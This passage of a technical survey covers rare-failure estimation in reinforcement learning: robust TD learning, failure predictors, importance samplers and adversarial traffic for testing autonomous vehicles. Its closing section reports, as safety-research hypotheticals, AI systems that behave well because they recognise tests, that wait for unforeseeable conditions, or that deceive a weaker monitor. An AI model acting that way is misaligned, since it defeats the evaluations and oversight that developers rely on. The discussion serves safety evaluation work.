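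Frank and colleagues mention that an algorithm could learn the true rates from data, but they expect this to be difficult. Estimating the fast route's rate to within 10% would take about 100,000 real trips, which the simulation was meant to avoid. Their convergence proof for approximate value functions assumes that the functions are linear and that all states share one failure rate, so it doesn't extend to deep critics.

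### Caution about events that never occurred

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, do without observed failures altogether. They assume that with probability κ somebody else controls the agent's next action, for instance an attacker who picks the worst one. The Q-learning target becomes

r + γ[(1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)]

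In the cliff-walking task, κ = 0.01 would add an expected loss of about 1 point at each cell beside the cliff, or 10 points over the ten cells along the edge. The detour loses only 2 points, so the agent would learn the longer path even if nobody had ever pushed it and its final policy made no random moves. It would only need to have stepped off the cliff often enough during exploration to learn the penalty for a fall.

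The method can't account for a disaster that none of the agent's own actions would cause. At the start of the two-route example, the worst available action is the safe route, worth 5 points. The minimum never includes the loss of 20,000, so the agent still prefers the fast route. The general version allows other controllers, such as one that acts at random, but they also choose from the agent's actions.

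Klima and colleagues prove that the learned values approach the ordinary optimal ones as κ shrinks to zero, and that they converge to a robust solution if κ stays constant. They report that their algorithm performs better than ordinary TD both early in learning and after convergence, and that it has some tolerance for small errors in the assumed model. The developer has to choose κ. The algorithm also needs a description of the event accurate enough to use in the update, whereas Frank and colleagues' algorithm needs a simulator that produces the event.

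### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Often nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) train a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's initial conditions, such as the shape of a race track. This predictor is again a value function, with a reward of 1 for each failure.

Suppose 1% of starting positions lead to a fall 10% of the time and all others are safe, so the overall failure rate is 0.001. A tester who knows the dangerous positions can test only those and multiply the observed share of falls by 0.01. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes 900 tests instead of about 100,000. The tester doesn't need to know the failure rate beforehand, only how often each kind of position occurs. If every position carried the same risk of 0.001, as on the fast route, the predictor would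 save no tests because no positions would be riskier than others.

In practice many conditions carry some risk. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each condition in proportion to its natural probability times √f, where *f* is its true failure probability. Relative to its natural probability, a condition where the agent fails 16% of the time is sampled four times as often as one where it fails 1% of the time. To do this, the algorithm draws a condition at random and accepts it with probability equal to the square root of the predictor's estimate of *f*. Drawing conditions takes little compute because the agent runs only on the accepted ones.

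The predictor needs examples of failure too. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid, which has to stay standing, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Learning a predictor from that agent alone would have taken far more episodes than the training itself. Uesato and colleagues instead used failures of earlier versions of the agent, which were more frequent and already recorded. The predictor also received the training stage and the amount of random exploration as inputs, so it could distinguish weak versions from strong ones. Its overall level of predicted risk doesn't have to be accurate, because doubling every prediction doesn't change how often conditions are sampled relative to one another, as long as no prediction exceeds 1.

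In the second task, the agent drove a simulated car, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The first three rows of the table give medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
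| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Estimates counted as good if they were within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are smaller for estimation than for search because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. For the humanoid, finding a failure took 77 hours with random testing and 76 minutes with the predictor, including 70 minutes to train it.

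The predictor also helped choose between agents. Of the 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank them. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Do strong agents fail like weak ones?

All of this assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as its predecessors. In a comparison that partly tests this assumption, Uesato and colleagues restarted the final agents from conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid, finding a failure this way took about 10,000 episodes, one-eleventh as many as random testing needed but some 300 times as many as the predictor needed. One of the five humanoids no longer failed in any of the old conditions, although it still failed in others. In the driving task, fewer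 than 20 of the old tracks could occur in the test, and none of them caused a crash.

An agent can therefore learn to handle the exact situations in which it used to fail but still fail in similar ones. The predictor works because it generalises to those similar situations.

The risk estimates are further evidence that the predictor did not neglect any kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues checked them against 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They argue that such neglect would have made the estimates erratic, because occasional failures would have had very large weights. But the check allowed estimates to be off by a factor of three, so a predictor that missed half of all failures would still pass, with estimates too low by a factor of two. They report similar results with other tolerances, which makes it less likely that the predictor missed a large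 share of failures in these two tasks.

The assumption could still fail elsewhere. Suppose early versions of a driving agent crash in tight bends, while the final version crashes only where the road surface changes. If the predictor assigns a failure probability of 0.25 to tight bends and one in a million to surface changes, the algorithm accepts half of the bends but only one in 1,000 surface changes. A few hundred tests would probably produce no crashes, so the agent would appear safe.

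Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. In the humanoid task, they used a network that predicts a higher risk for conditions far from its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Random tests protect against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but they are unlikely to catch a failure that occurs once in 110,000 episodes.

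### Failures that build up over many steps

Chance can act throughout an episode, not only on its initial conditions. A robot may fall after 20 small pushes in the same direction, none unusual on its own. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a sampler that chooses the disturbance at every step based on the current state. If π is the natural probability of a disturbance and *q* is its probability under the sampler, the weight of a whole run is the product of π ÷ *q* over all steps. The laws of motion are the same under both, so they cancel out and the tester does not need to know them.

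If the disturbances account for all the chance in the system, the ideal sampler is

q(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) ÷ V(s)

where V and Q are failure probabilities. In the earlier example of a drone that sinks through ten levels with a probability of 0.1 each time, this sampler makes the drone sink at every level. Each simulated flight ends in a crash with a weight of 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is exactly the probability of a crash. One flight would be enough, but only for a tester who already has the value function that the simulation is meant to estimate.

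A poor sampler can be worse than none, because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose a shock naturally occurs on 10% of steps and the sampler raises this to 50% everywhere. The weight for each step is 0.2 with a shock and 1.8 without one. These weights average 1, but their squares average 1.64. Over 20 steps, the average square grows to 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. It would take about 2 million runs to estimate even the average weight, which is known to be 1, to within 10%. About one run in a million would have no shocks, and its weight would be about 127,000.

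Corso and colleagues tested their samplers on a pendulum that a simple controller had to keep upright for 20 steps while random torques pushed it. The pendulum fell in about one run in 40,000 when the torques came from a short list of values, and one in 51,000 when they could take any value. The researchers started training with a mild definition of failure and gradually tightened it, so that a fixed share of runs always counted as failures. This requires a graded measure of how close a run came to failure.

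The next table gives the average error in the estimated failure rate after 50,000 runs, in which ordinary simulation meets about one failure.

| Method | Listed torques | Any torque |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 99% | 103% |
| One sampler | 22% | 51% |
| Two samplers | 18% | 10% |
| Four samplers | 11% | 14% |

The 51% arose because the pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and with freely varying torques a single sampler usually discovered only one side. Its estimates were about half the true rate in all ten trials, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so their consistency would have falsely reassured a tester. Several samplers could cover both sides by specialising in different ones. The smallest errors in the table are near the limit of what the experiment could detect, because the reference values come from 5 million ordinary runs with only about 100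 failures each.

Corso and colleagues also trained a version that learns Q by bootstrapping and derives the sampler from it, but its error was at least 30% in every setting. The table shows the version that learns from whole runs. Subtracting a learned estimate of the failure probability made that version's results worse, perhaps because the network represented such small numbers badly. Both versions failed in early tests with many simultaneous disturbances.

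### Testing automated vehicles

Road traffic combines long sequences with many simultaneous disturbances. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that an average American driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Showing that an automated vehicle is as safe can take hundreds of millions of test miles.

Feng and colleagues train the simulated traffic around the vehicle. Most of the time the other cars behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. Each test is weighted by the natural probability of these manoeuvres divided by their learned probability.

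Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins the critical ones. Whether a step is critical depends on a measure of the crash risk over the next second or so. In a preliminary task, eight cars learned to make the test vehicle crash. Removing the uncritical steps eliminated 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps. PPO learned to cause crashes from the remaining data but made no progress when trained on all the data. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the test vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into its path. Deleting the 28 uncritical steps in between lets the reward for the crash reach the first manoeuvre directly.

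In the actual tests, the cars should make the estimated crash rate precise rather than cause as many crashes as possible. Their reward is therefore zero if there is no crash and minus the product of two importance weights if there is one, so they learn to avoid crashes with large weights. When they learned from data collected by their own changing policy, the estimated crash rate was too low, so Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed policy.

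The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

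Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic on the 400-metre highway to check the result. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the rates agreed after weighting, both overall and for different types of crash. The natural tests contained about 37 crashes, so they estimate the overall rate to within about 16%.

The last two rows come from a Lincoln sedan with open-source driving software. It drove on two closed tracks in Michigan, a 4-kilometre highway and a small network of city streets. The other cars were simulated and added to the sedan's view of the road, so crashes did no damage. The figure of 25 million natural tests presumably follows from the estimated crash rate, since nobody drove that many. The track results therefore show that the estimate settled quickly, but they lack the independent check that the simulation results had.

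The tests varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather, lighting or road works, which Feng and colleagues leave to future extensions. If low sun blinds a vehicle's camera, no manoeuvre by a simulated car will reveal it. Importance weights can correct the frequency of events that the simulator produces, but an event that it never produces contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever its true probability.

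Other work uses dangerous cases to improve the driving policy itself. In *CurricuVLM* (2025), a vision-language model analyses the policy's critical situations. The system then changes the paths of surrounding cars to create new situations that target the policy's weaknesses, and gradually mixes these with ordinary driving. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains the policy against an opponent that distorts what the vehicle perceives. It criticises earlier methods for spreading the distortions over moments that aren't critical, and concentrates on the few moments when an error could cause a crash.

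Training more often on dangerous cases without importance weights distorts the critic's values, just as uncorrected balanced batches do. This may do little harm when the policy only has to learn to brake in time. When it has to choose between a slightly risky action and a safer one that gives up some reward, the exaggerated failure rate can determine which it picks.

### Estimating a risk without an example of failure

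The methods that measure a failure rate all need simulated failures, or at least near failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that simulating failures may not be enough for advanced AI systems. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that should never propose anything causing large-scale harm. Developers can search for inputs that lead to such a proposal and train the assistant not to make it. But users may try inputs the developers never considered, and some will search harder than the developers did. The assistant might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

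The last possibility would undermine learning from weaker agents, since an earlier version that couldn't recognise tests would fail in different situations. The center expects that even a deceptive system would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Testers might never see this happen, but the system would still be much more likely than a harmless one to cause a catastrophe. Even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore expose it.

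The suggested method is to calculate the probability from the structure of the network. Suppose a proposal is catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand inputs are enough to observe each quantity separately, but no search could find all 20 too large at once by chance.

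One version of this idea follows the distribution of the network's internal values from layer to layer. It describes the inputs by a normal distribution, calculates the mean and covariance after the first layer, treats the result as normal again, and continues to the output. This can greatly underestimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an output above 5 means catastrophe, and the output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 on 99.9% of inputs and around 6 on the other 0.1%. The true probability of catastrophe is about one in 1,200. A single normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance puts it at about one in 2 million, because the rare group hardly changes the mean or variance.

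A second version replaces the normal distribution with independent features, each active on only some inputs. The center notes a similar weakness in this version, which is that training rewards features that describe typical behaviour and so may leave out a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. How to define a better training objective is an open question.

The center considers the layer-by-layer approach itself fundamentally flawed. In one of its examples, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second calculates the same function again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. Because the method does not keep track of how the first answer was calculated, it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a match at only 50%. Modelling all layers together would solve this problem but raise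 others.

The document, which cites work from 2024, reports that these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in the center's experiments. Accurate estimates are also infeasible in general, because calculating such probabilities for arbitrary functions is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for NP-hard problems. The center hopes an estimate can still be good enough if it uses all the information that went into training the system.

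Even a good estimation method would also need a detector that recognises catastrophic proposals and a realistic distribution of inputs. The center says that it doesn't yet know how to build a reliable detector. A weaker, trusted AI system could do the checking, but a more capable system might deceive it. The inputs matter because a deceptive system could wait for an event that the developers can't foresee or imitate. The estimated probability of catastrophe on their inputs could then be tiny and correct, and the system would still be dangerous.
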